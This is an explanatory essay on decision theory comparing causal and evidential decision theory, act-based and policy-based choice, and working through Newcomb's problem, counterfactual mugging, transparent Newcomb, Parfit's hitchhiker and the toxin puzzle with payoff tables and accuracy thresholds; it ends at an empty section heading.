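# Whether rational policies may depend on outcomes the agent knows did not occur

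## Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Most of the field assumes that an agent should take into account what it has learned, and that possibilities it has ruled out no longer matter. A small group of thought experiments challenges that assumption. In the best known, from the LessWrong forum post *Counterfactual Mugging*, an honest being called Omega, who reliably predicts what people would do, has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent is someone who would pay the $100 on tails. Paying now gains the agent nothing, but before the toss, an agent disposed to pay could expect to come out well ahead. Can it be rational to pay because of a prize the agent knows it did not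 win?

The answer depends largely on whether the agent is choosing an act or a policy. In everyday decisions the two amount to the same thing, so the distinction is easy to miss, and we need a little formalism to see exactly when they differ.

### States, acts and expected utility

A decision problem starts with the acts open to the agent and the states of the world it is unsure about. The states have to exclude one another and cover every possibility between them. An act together with a state fixes an outcome, and utility is a number measuring how much the agent wants that outcome. (The examples below treat dollars as utility, ignoring the fact that a second million usually matters less than the first.) The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might yield, each weighted by its probability. In the simplest case, with a for an act and s for a state:

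EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s)

This formula gives each state the same probability whatever the agent does, which can lead to badly wrong answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. His mistake is to ignore that studying raises his chance of passing. The usual remedy, as in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, is to require states that are independent of the acts.

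Independence can be causal or evidential. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. That result is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but it doesn't cause it to. Similarly, an act can be a sign of a state without influencing it. Decision theorists disagree about what to do in such cases, and their two answers lead to the two main theories.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the state conditional on the act, P(s | a), which is P(s and a) divided by P(a):

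EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Causal decision theory (CDT) keeps the plain P(s), but is careful about what counts as a state. In David Lewis's version a state is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. The agent cannot influence which of these hypotheses is true, so its act gives it no reason to shift their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s), where the states lie outside the agent's causal influence

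In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) attribute the whole difference between the two theories to one factor. EDT uses P(s | a), the probability of the state given the act, where CDT uses P(s). The philosopher Schwarz writes both theories as a single formula, in which the agent supposes that it performs the act and asks how probable each outcome then is. The formula gives EDT if the agent supposes that it in fact performs the act, and CDT if it asks what would happen if it were to perform the act.

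### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers, made people care about the difference. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) describes a predictor that is almost certainly correct this time, though not infallible. It has often been right before and, as far as the agent knows, has never been wrong.

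| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to the dominance argument, the agent should take both boxes because the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way taking both leaves the agent $1,000 richer than taking only the opaque one. CDT gives the same answer whatever the agent believes about the contents. If q is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

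The argument from expected returns instead favours taking one box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. An agent who takes one box can then expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while an agent who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. This is the EDT calculation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, use 75% accuracy and still get $750,000 against $251,000. Taking one box has the higher expected return whenever accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the problem is less exotic than it looks. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of employers judging whether a worker is trustworthy and parents guessing what their children intend. Such predictions are often wrong, but much more accurate than chance.

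Two-boxers know that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrationality, and that being rewarded for an act doesn't make it rational. They hold this view even if the predictor cannot err, because the one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 would have gotten $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, given what was in them. Some two-boxers add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, even though the act itself is a mistake.

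The conditional probability can also mislead. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats and has unpleasant side effects. Someone hands an agent a kitten that it would enjoy petting. People who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite, so EDT counts against petting. But petting doesn't cause infection, and refusing only spares the agent evidence that it is infected, so an agent following CDT pets the kitten.

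Professional philosophers have not settled the matter. In the 2020 survey of the profession by the research index PhilPapers, 39.03% of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned toward two boxes, and 31.19% one box, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Most of the rest gave some other answer. A further 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Specialists seem to lean much more heavily one way: a tabulation on the same forum, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, has 73% of 48 decision theorists for two boxes and 21% for one. (Its column of differences has 58 points at that row, where subtraction gives 52, so one of the figures is off. The lean is large in any case.)

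### From acts to policies

In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing between hearing the rules and choosing, but in most real decisions the agent observes something before acting. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before taking an observation into account. Updating replaces the prior with probabilities conditional on the observation. After the agent observes o, its probability for s becomes P(s | o) = P(s and o) / P(o).

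A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, so two acts and two possible observations give four policies. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility under the prior. Cooper and colleagues describe it as the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, perhaps hypothetical, point before it faced the problem. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is one-boxing. They note that causal decision theorists can agree only if the earlier point comes before whatever the predictor bases its forecast on. If the predictor uses the agent's DNA at birth, causal decision theory recommends two-boxing from every later point.

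The agent can follow one of two procedures. It can wait for the observation, update, and choose the best act. Or it can use its prior to find the best policy, then do what that policy assigns to the observation it makes. Under a condition that nearly every ordinary decision meets, the two procedures lead to the same result, though the second takes more work.

The condition is that what happens after an observation depends only on the world and on the act the agent takes after that observation. Acts that the policy assigns to other observations make no difference to it, and the policy makes no difference to how likely each observation is. Write π for a policy and π(o) for the act it assigns to o. The policy's expected utility by the prior, V(π), is then

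V(π) = Σₒ P(o) × U(π(o) | o)

where U(a | o) is the expected utility of act a by the updated probabilities, Σₛ P(s | o) × u(a, s). There is one term for each observation, and each term contains just one of the agent's choices. Now suppose that some policy is ex ante optimal but that, after a certain observation o with a probability above zero, updating favours a different act b. Switch the policy to b at o and leave everything else alone. The term for o goes up, by P(o) times the advantage of b, and no other term moves. So the total goes up, and the policy wasn't optimal after all. It works in the other direction too: an agent who picks the best act in every term has made the whole sum as large as it can be.

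P(o) appears in this argument only as a positive multiplier, so it affects how much a mistake at o would reduce prior expected utility, but not which act is best there. Either CDT or EDT can supply the probabilities inside U. An evidential theorist can replace P(s | o) with P(s | o, a), and the same proof holds as long as the act at o is evidence only about what happens after o.

For example, a commuter will hear a forecast of either rain or fine weather and then decide whether to carry an umbrella. His prior probability is 0.3 for a rain forecast and 0.7 for a fine one. His probability of rain will be 0.8 after a rain forecast and 0.1 after a fine one, so his prior probability of rain is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 10 to him if the weather stays dry and 0 if it rains. Carrying it is worth 8 if the weather stays dry, since it is a nuisance to carry,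 and 6 if it rains.

If he updates on a rain forecast, carrying is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4, and leaving it 0.2 × 10 = 2. If he updates on a fine forecast, carrying is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8, and leaving it 0.9 × 10 = 9. He carries it in the first case and leaves it at home in the second. Scoring all four policies by the prior picks out the same behaviour:

| Policy | Term for a rain forecast | Term for a fine forecast | Expected utility by the prior |
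|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 0.3 × 6.4 = 1.92 | 0.7 × 7.8 = 5.46 | 7.38 |
| Carry only after a rain forecast | 0.3 × 6.4 = 1.92 | 0.7 × 9 = 6.30 | 8.22 |
| Carry only after a fine forecast | 0.3 × 2 = 0.60 | 0.7 × 7.8 = 5.46 | 6.06 |
| Never carry | 0.3 × 2 = 0.60 | 0.7 × 9 = 6.30 | 6.90 |

The figure in each forecast column depends only on what he does after that forecast. He could fill in the rain column on one day and the fine column on another, and choose the larger entry in each without looking at the other column.

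The forecast also helps him, raising his expected value from 7.38 to 8.22. Without it he would have to choose the same act in both columns, and the best choice would be to carry in both. Where the sum separates like this, free information cannot make an agent expect to do worse, because choosing the best act for each column does at least as well as choosing one act for all of them. How far this result extends is disputed. Schwarz thinks the classic general proof, by I. J. Good, is too quick, and suspects that the philosopher Brian Skyrms's repair of it also fails.

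### When one branch pays for another

In an extended version of the example, a café owner knows the commuter very well. On this one morning, if the forecast is rain, she will give him a free breakfast worth 5 if she has predicted that he would carry his umbrella after a fine forecast. If the forecast is fine, she gives him no breakfast, whatever he does. He settles on his policy the night before, she makes her prediction after that, and she leaves town the next day, so he has no reputation to protect. We assume for now that her predictions are never wrong.

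Each forecast, with everything that would follow it, is a branch: one of the ways the chance event could turn out. The payoff in the rain-forecast branch now depends on what he would do in the fine-forecast branch. Writing R for a rain forecast and F for a fine one:

V(π) = 0.3 × [U(π(R) | R) + 5 if π(F) is to carry] + 0.7 × U(π(F) | F)

His choice for a fine forecast, π(F), appears in both terms, so he can no longer settle each term separately. The breakfast adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to the value of each of the two policies that have him carry the umbrella after a fine forecast. Always carrying it rises from 7.38 to 8.88, while carrying it only after a rain forecast stays at 8.22, so always carrying it is now the ex ante optimal policy.

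In the morning the forecast is fine, and he updates on it. Carrying the umbrella is worth 7.8 and leaving it at home is worth 9, as before, because the breakfast was on offer only in the other branch. So he leaves it at home, departing from the best policy by choosing the best act given what he knows.

Carrying the umbrella on a fine forecast loses him 1.2 in a branch with probability 0.7, an expected loss of 0.84 under the prior, and gains him 1.5 from the other branch. If the café owner is right only with probability p, this policy changes his chance of breakfast, given a rain forecast, from 1 − p to p. The gain is then 1.5 × (2p − 1), which exceeds 0.84 when p is above 0.78. Below that, updating and the ex ante optimal policy agree, although the terms are still linked. A conflict is possible because the sum does not separate, but whether one arises depends on the stakes and the predictor's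 accuracy.

The umbrella puzzle arises because the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent does in another. In Newcomb's problem, the two sides disagree about which probability of a full box to use, P(s) or P(s | a). In the umbrella case, everyone agrees that after a fine forecast the probability of rain is 0.1 and the probability of a free breakfast is zero. Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should leave the umbrella at home. Carrying it would be evidence that the café owner predicted he would, and so evidence that he would have had breakfast had the forecast been rain. But the forecast was fine, so this evidence adds nothing to what he can expect now. Updating correctly gives the unrealised branch a probability of zero, which removes its term from the calculation and, with it, the main reason for the policy. The remaining dispute is whether that term should still count in the choice.

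Reading the forecast now hurts him, too. If he never read it, he would carry the umbrella, the café owner would predict this, and his expected utility would be 8.88, compared with 8.22 if he reads it and updates. The night before, he would give up as much as 0.66 in utility to avoid reading it.

Correctly predicting its own later acts does not solve the agent's problem. Everitt and colleagues attribute an agent's changes of mind to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly anticipates what it will do later. That explanation fits someone who swears every evening to get up early, but not a commuter who knows the night before that he will leave the umbrella at home if the forecast is fine. The commuter can plan on that basis without error, but the café owner also knows what he will do, so the commuter's accurate plan is worth 8.22.

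Many things could play the café owner's part. Cooper and colleagues use the word "dependants" for parts of the environment whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy, whether because someone has predicted the agent or because someone else reasons as it does. A dependant can link two branches when its response affects the payoff in one and depends on what the agent would do in the other. Economists studying preferences that are not separable across branches have found a similar conflict between two requirements, which Galanis, an economist at City, University of London, describes. Dynamic consistency ensures that a plan that was best at the outset stays best at every later stage. What economists call consequentialism (not the moral theory of that name) requires that preferences after an observation ignore past actions, forgone payoffs and events that did not occur. The commuter automatically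 satisfies both when he has only the forecast to consider, but he has to give one up once the café owner is involved.

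## Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's best policy conflicts with its best act, as the commuter's did in the free breakfast example, but the sums are larger and there is only one choice. In Vladimir Nesov's original version, *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. The agent makes a choice only on tails, so its policy is what it does when Omega asks.

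If Omega's predictions are never wrong, the payoffs are as follows:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when Omega asks | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, but after the coin lands tails, paying costs the agent $100 and brings in nothing.

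If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent to pay regardless of what it predicted. The agent therefore learns nothing about the prediction from being asked, and the story is consistent whether the agent pays or refuses. Some early readers missed this rule and thought the story contradicted itself, since Omega would have no reason to ask someone it knew would refuse.

### What the stipulations rule out

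Nesov adds several conditions, which remove the ordinary reasons for paying or refusing.

Omega is honest, and the agent knows it. Without this condition, the sensible response is to suspect a trick. A commenter under Nesov's post, posing as Omega, told the other readers that a coin had landed tails and asked each of them for $100. One replied, "I don't believe you." Omega must also be honest about the whole procedure, not just the result of the toss. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* considers a swindler who keeps tossing until the coin lands tails and only then asks for money. A policy of paying him loses money and can never win a prize, so an agent that chooses the best policy refuses. Barnett points out that this is a different decision problem, and that an agent can refuse the swindler and still pay Omega.

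Distrust may explain some of the reluctance to pay. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on the case, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people agree to pay once they imagine Omega as a regular part of the world that often makes such requests. But this framing can also suggest that the agent will meet Omega again, which would give the agent a different reason to pay.

Nesov therefore specifies that the agent will never see Omega again and that its choice will have no other effects. If the deal came up repeatedly and Omega judged people by their record, paying $100 would be a cheap way to earn a good one, because each further round is worth $4,950 on average to someone Omega expects to pay. Even an agent that cares only about the effects of its acts could then pay. According to the LessWrong entry, CDT also seems to favour paying in the repeated case.

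The agent also has no chance to commit beforehand, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. Nesov describes how, with advance notice, it could have signed a contract with a third party, agreeing to lose $1,000 if it refused Omega the $100. After tails, it would then be choosing between losing $100 and losing $1,000, and nobody would find paying puzzling. The LessWrong entry reports general agreement that an agent who can commit in advance should do so.

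On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some world. If a quantum event settled the toss, another version of the agent would really have seen heads, and paying could look like a generous gift to that version. Nesov's last condition rules this out. The coin is deterministic, so it lands tails in nearly all of these worlds, and the agent does not care about the few exceptions, so nobody it cares about receives the $10,000.

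A reply in the discussion explained that a deterministic coin can be called fair because the odds need to be even only for the agent, before it learns the result. Omega might even have foreseen the result of a toss that is still a thousand years away. Another commenter added that, in that case, Omega's foresight must not have influenced its decision to offer the deal. Otherwise Omega could choose to offer the deal only when it foresaw tails, and the agent would be dealing with the swindler again.

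### Earlier and later versions

In 2007, before Nesov proposed his case, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a version by Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Every day a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. He can give the beggar a penny or keep it. The god gives him a gold coin if and only if he would have given a penny had he met a beggar instead.

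Von Korff wanted a rule under which people would take one box in Newcomb's problem but wouldn't have to avoid harmless acts merely because they are bad signs, as EDT requires in the kitten case. He proposed planning all one's future decisions now to maximise current expected utility, then sticking to the plan. A traveller who follows this rule gives the beggar the penny, even if he cares only about himself. Easwaran found this very odd. Von Korff replied that if the gods were people's only source of food, everyone would see the generous doing well and generosity would quickly spread.

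His reply relies on repetition. A traveller who gives pennies to beggars for a year also meets many gods, and ends the year richer than his stingy neighbour. Nesov's agent meets the equivalent of one beggar and never meets a god, so it has no such record of success.

In July 2009 Yudkowsky discussed the case in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, swapping heads and tails and raising the sums to $1,000 and $1,000,000. He first credited it to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, then added a correction saying that Nesov had invented this formulation independently and that the book contains a related puzzle about a transparent box.

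Barnett uses a version called the Curious Benefactor, adapted from a 2014 paper by Hintze. A wealthy psychologist asks for $5 if a coin lands tails and would have paid $1,000,000 if it had landed heads. Paying $5 feels less foolish than paying $100, but after tails the agent gets nothing in return for either.

### How accurate the predictor must be

The conflict doesn't require a perfect predictor. Suppose that Omega is right with probability p, both about agents who would pay and about agents who would refuse. On heads, an agent who would have paid gets the $10,000 with probability p. An agent who would have refused gets it only if Omega is mistaken, so with probability 1 − p. Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

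V(pay) = ½ × p × $10,000 − ½ × $100

V(refuse) = ½ × (1 − p) × $10,000

Paying is the better policy when p × 10,000 − 100 is greater than (1 − p) × 10,000, which simplifies to 20,000p > 10,100, or p > 0.505. The predictor therefore has to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss for paying to be better. At exactly 50.5% accuracy, both policies are worth $2,475.

For other stakes, let C be the cost of paying on tails and B the prize on heads. With a fair coin, paying is the better policy when

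p > ½ + C / 2B

Only the ratio of cost to prize matters. Doubling both sums leaves the threshold where it was.

| Cost on tails | Prize on heads | Value of paying, with a perfect predictor | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 (Curious Benefactor) | $1,000,000 | $499,997.50 | above 50.00025% |
| $1,000 (Yudkowsky's version) | $1,000,000 | $499,500 | above 50.05% |
| $100 (Nesov's version) | $10,000 | $4,950 | above 50.5% |
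| $100 | $1,000 | $450 | above 55% |
| $100 | $200 | $50 | above 75% |
| $100 | $100 | $0 | never better |

Yudkowsky's version has the same 50.05% threshold for predictor accuracy as Newcomb's problem, because in both the agent weighs $1,000 against a possible $1 million, and the chance of getting the million depends on how reliably the prediction matches the agent's choice.

The value of agreeing to pay also depends on the coin's bias. One commenter reversed Nesov's sums and asked whether anyone would want to be the sort of person who gives up $10,000 on tails for $100 on heads. With a fair coin, that policy loses $4,950 on average. Another commenter replied that the answer depends on how often Omega asks for the money. If it asks only one time in a billion and otherwise pays $100 to those who would have agreed, the policy is worth almost $100. In general, if t is the probability of tails,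 agreeing to pay is worthwhile when (1 − t) × (2p − 1) × B exceeds t × C. The commuter's threshold of 0.78 comes from the same formula.

A real predictor might be better at recognising payers than refusers. In that case there is no single accuracy p, and we have to compare two probabilities: the chance that Omega rewards an agent who would pay and the chance that it rewards one who would not. At Nesov's stakes with a fair coin, paying is the better policy if the first is higher by more than one percentage point. (All of this assumes that no rival predictor is rewarding people for refusing.)

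After tails, refusing leaves the agent $100 better off however accurate Omega's predictions are. So below 50.5% accuracy, refusing is both the best policy and the best act. Above 50.5%, the best policy is to pay, but the best act after tails is still to refuse.

### What the theories recommend

An agent following CDT refuses to pay. As Barnett explains, it conditions on everything it has observed, including the coin landing tails, so it leaves the possibility of heads out of its calculation. Paying would lose it $100 and have no other effect.

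This agent would refuse to pay even if it forgot the result of the toss. It would then give heads a probability of one half, but any prediction Omega makes if the coin lands heads depends on facts about the agent that were already in place when Omega asked. The agent can't causally influence those facts, so it would consider the $10,000 equally likely whether it paid or refused, and would keep its $100.

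The timing of the choice matters here, as it does in Newcomb's problem. The UDT entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI alignment, describes a case in which Omega scans the agent and bases its prediction on the scan. If a CDT agent can commit itself before the scan, it commits to paying.

An agent following EDT refuses as well, which may seem surprising, since it takes one box in Newcomb's problem on the strength of a correlation that CDT ignores. That correlation is still there in counterfactual mugging but, like the commuter's evidence about the breakfast he missed, it concerns only money in the branch that didn't happen. Given tails, the expected utility of paying is

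EU(pay | tails) = P(heads | tails, pay) × $10,000 − $100 = 0 × $10,000 − $100 = −$100

Refusing to pay is worth $0. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent doesn't know whether the box is full, so taking one box is evidence of money it may still collect.

Unlike the CDT agent, the EDT agent would pay if it could forget the result of the toss. It would again assign heads a probability of one half, so the evidence its act provides about Omega's prediction would matter again. For the same reason, it would agree to pay if Omega asked before the toss. The Alignment Forum entry treats counterfactual mugging as a case where both CDT and EDT are dynamically inconsistent, because agents following either theory see the value of agreeing beforehand but refuse to pay when asked after the toss.

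Timeless decision theory (TDT), a precursor of FDT, was Yudkowsky's attempt to improve on both theories. *Timeless Decision Theory* extends causal theorists' diagrams of cause and effect to also show correlations between separate computations. The agent appears in the diagram as a computation. If Omega predicts the agent's choice by using the same reasoning as the agent, the choice and the prediction are no longer independent. A TDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

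This removes one obstacle to paying in counterfactual mugging, the assumption that the prediction stays fixed whatever the agent chooses. But the agent's observation of tails remains an obstacle. Yudkowsky's formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* evaluates what would follow from setting the agent's output to each possible value, given the agent's evidence. When that evidence includes the result of the toss, the formula compares only outcomes in which the coin landed tails, and none of them includes the prize.

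Yudkowsky was unhappy with this result and wrote in a July 2009 post that he wanted to answer "Yes" but had no general theory that gave that answer. He argued that an agent that expected many such problems would modify itself into one that pays. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, then act on that decision even though he did know, but he had no good formal way to describe this.

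The Alignment Forum wiki entry says a TDT agent refuses to pay, because it considers what it would have committed to given everything it has observed so far. The LessWrong wiki entry says TDT's answer is undefined. Refusal seems the better reading, since it follows from the theory's formula and matches what Yudkowsky wrote about his own theory.

UDT recommends paying. Wei Dai proposed the theory in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with counterfactual mugging as the first worked example. He writes the situation as a short computer program in which the agent starts with $100. Dai swaps heads and tails, but the sums here keep Nesov's labels. If the agent's rule is to pay, it ends with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If its rule is to refuse, it ends with $100 either way, so paying is again better by $4,950 on average. The agent never sets the probability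 of heads to zero, so the $10,000 stays in the calculation after the coin has landed tails. Dai adds the condition that choosing to pay must raise the probability that Omega predicts payment by a large enough margin, which at these stakes is the one percentage point calculated above.

An agent that chooses among policies may still refuse to pay if it evaluates them using updated probabilities. Barnett defends his policy-based causal decision theory, in which the agent evaluates the causal effects of having one policy rather than another. The policy precedes and influences both the agent's act and the prediction. But Barnett notes that this leaves open how the agent should treat the coin. If it holds the coin fixed at tails, a policy of paying only loses $5 in the Curious Benefactor case, so the agent refuses. If it treats the coin as still having an even chance of either result, paying has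 an expected value of $499,997.50 and refusing has an expected value of zero. Barnett chooses the second option and admits that ignoring evidence about one's actual situation looks irrational at first sight.

### Whether paying counts as winning

Nesov's calculation favours paying, but he ended his post by questioning whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning". "Winning" refers to the LessWrong slogan that rationalists should win, which one-boxers use against two-boxers. In Newcomb's problem it's easy to see who wins, because one-boxers usually end up richer.

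Suppose instead that two agents meet Omega after the coin lands tails, and only one of them pays. The one who refuses ends up $100 richer than the one who pays, so, as the LessWrong entry notes, the slogan could be taken as advice not to pay. A commenter under Nesov's post similarly argued that an agent should judge its options by the information it has, and that refusing then wins, "at least in this world". The payer comes out ahead only if we average over both results of the toss. The two sides disagree about whether to include the result that didn't happen, so the slogan can't settle the matter.

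Another commenter in the same discussion tried to make paying Omega seem natural with a story about a lottery. A company sells 100 tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. After 98 have lost, a seller calls at a man's house while he is out. His neighbour Bob uses his own money to buy him one of the last two tickets, which is then worth $5,000. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Many people would pay him, even though the ticket is now worthless and the man never agreed to buy it. One commenter who thought he should pay Bob was asked whether he would also pay Omega, since the two cases were supposed to be exactly analogous.

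Others replied that they are not. The man will still live next door to Bob, so he has reason to pay the $100 partly to maintain their friendship and to encourage Bob to do similar favours in future. The story also doesn't include the condition that Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected the man not to pay him back for a losing ticket. Without that condition, the payoff on a win doesn't depend on what the man would do after a loss, and that dependence is what makes Nesov's case difficult. Bob also spent $100 on the favour, whereas Omega spent nothing. The story would be much closer to Nesov's case if Bob were a stranger about to leave town, had got the ticket for free, and would have handed over the winnings only if he was sure of being paid for a loss. But it would then be much less obvious that the man should pay.

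## Related cases and how they differ

People use several cases, including Bob's lottery ticket, to make counterfactual mugging look more familiar. The better-known ones also involve an agent that benefits from having a certain policy, then reaches a point where carrying it out looks like a pure loss. But they differ in what the agent knows when it acts, which outcome it knows did not occur, and whether it is rewarded in the branch it is actually in. An argument that works for one case can therefore fail for another.

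### Newcomb's problem with nothing hidden

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978) describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the subject takes the contents of the opaque box and sees what he has got before deciding whether to take the thousand dollars in the other box as well. Other versions make both boxes transparent.

An agent who sees the million can take $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and an agent who sees an empty box can take nothing or $1,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes, as it did when one of them was opaque. EDT now agrees, because the agent already knows what the boxes hold and its choice can't be evidence that they hold more. An accurate predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so, as Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories*, followers of both theories tend to end up poor. Evidential theorists object that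 two-boxers end up poorer in the original problem, and here the same objection applies to them. Not everyone takes the objection seriously. According to Greene, the philosopher Arntzenius calls people who would leave the thousand "insane".

An agent that can see into the boxes has four policies instead of two. The forum post *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* names the agents that follow them. A one-boxer takes one box whatever it sees, and a two-boxer always takes both. A conformist takes one box if the million is there and both if it isn't, while a rebel does the reverse.

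Suppose a perfect predictor fills the box if the agent is going to take only that box. No prediction about a rebel can then come true, because he takes both boxes if he sees the million and only the empty box if he doesn't. Either prediction about a conformist would come true, so the predictor can leave the box empty and still be right. The forum post *Counterfactual Strategies* describes this danger for anyone who hasn't committed to taking a visibly empty box.

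A comment on *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* gives a way round this. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do if it saw a full box, and fills the box if the agent would then take only that one. A rebel gets an empty box, and his taking it proves nobody wrong. The predictor could also forecast the agent's response to an empty box, but that rule rewards different people:

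| Policy | Payoff if the predictor forecasts the response to a full box | Payoff if the predictor forecasts the response to an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The rebel does worst under one rule and best under the other, so "transparent Newcomb" names a different problem under each rule. Below, it refers to the version with the full-box rule. An agent who sees the million in that version gives up $1,000 to keep to its policy. The outcome that did not occur is an empty box, and the agent can see the million that its policy earned.

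### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the hitchhiker case in 1984, and Barnett uses his version. A woman's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and she stops the only other driver. She can't pay him now, but she promises a large reward once they reach her home. She can't deceive anyone, because a blush or her tone of voice always gives her away. The driver will take her only if she will really pay. Other versions instead make the driver very good at predicting people.

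Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her and the reward is $1,000:

| | Driver expects her to pay | Driver expects her to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay once home | $999,000 | $0 |
| She would refuse once home | $1,000,000 | $0 |

These are the payoffs of transparent Newcomb, each reduced by $1,000. (The hitchhiker has no choice equivalent to leaving the thousand beside an empty box, since she has nothing to decide if the driver abandons her.) If the driver is right with probability p, the policy of paying is worth p × $999,000 and the policy of refusing is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Paying is better when p exceeds about 50.025%. If the driver is right 99% of the time, paying is worth $989,010 and refusing is worth $10,000.

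Under both CDT and EDT, the hitchhiker should keep her money once she is home, since nothing she does then can put her back in the desert. As Barnett notes, a hitchhiker who follows either theory can't convincingly promise to pay, so the driver leaves without her.

We are inclined to think the hitchhiker should pay partly because she gave her word and the driver saved her life, which are reasons unrelated to policies. To set them aside, we can imagine a driver who rescues people only to win a bet about his own judgement and who will throw her payment into the sea.

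### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case in which an agent can earn money for an intention. A billionaire offers the agent $1 million if, at midnight tonight, the agent intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and if it finds one, the money is in the agent's account by ten in the morning. He is then free to change his mind and not drink.

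Kavka puts no price on the illness. If avoiding it is worth $10,000, the payoffs are:

| | Scanner finds the intention | Scanner finds no intention |
|---|---|---|
| Drink the toxin | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| Don't drink it | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the contract forbids the agent from making himself intend to drink by hiring someone to kill him if he doesn't, signing away his fortune as a penalty, paying a hypnotist to implant the intention, or arranging to forget the relevant facts. He also can't reason like a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, because he has no evidence that drinking goes with being paid. Either he is the first person to get the offer or, in Kavka's alternative version, past winners drank less often than past losers.

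He would gladly be ill for a day in return for the million, yet he seems unable to form the intention to drink. Kavka explains this by saying that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. The million gives him a reason to *intend* to drink, but when the afternoon comes he will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If he knows this at midnight, he doesn't intend to drink, even if he tells himself that he will. Kavka compares intentions with beliefs, which we can't adopt merely because having them would benefit us.

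The scanner reads the agent's mind at midnight and does not predict what he will do in the afternoon. He could sincerely intend to drink, change his mind in the morning and keep the money, and the scanner would still have been right. But he can't plan on changing his mind, because then he never had the intention. An agent who foresees his own choices correctly and never changes his mind without new information gets the million only if he will in fact drink, which puts him in a position very close to the hitchhiker's.

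The intention would be valuable even with a much poorer scanner. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) models the case with a fallible lie detector and puts the accuracy of current methods at 70% to 80% for both true and false statements. At 75%, someone who truthfully states the intention has a 75% chance of the million, compared with 25% for someone who lies about it. The intention therefore adds $500,000 to the expected winnings, or $490,000 after subtracting $10,000 for the illness. Wapner nevertheless concludes that the course of action the model favours is irrational, so a rational player can't use it.

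### When refusing contradicts the story

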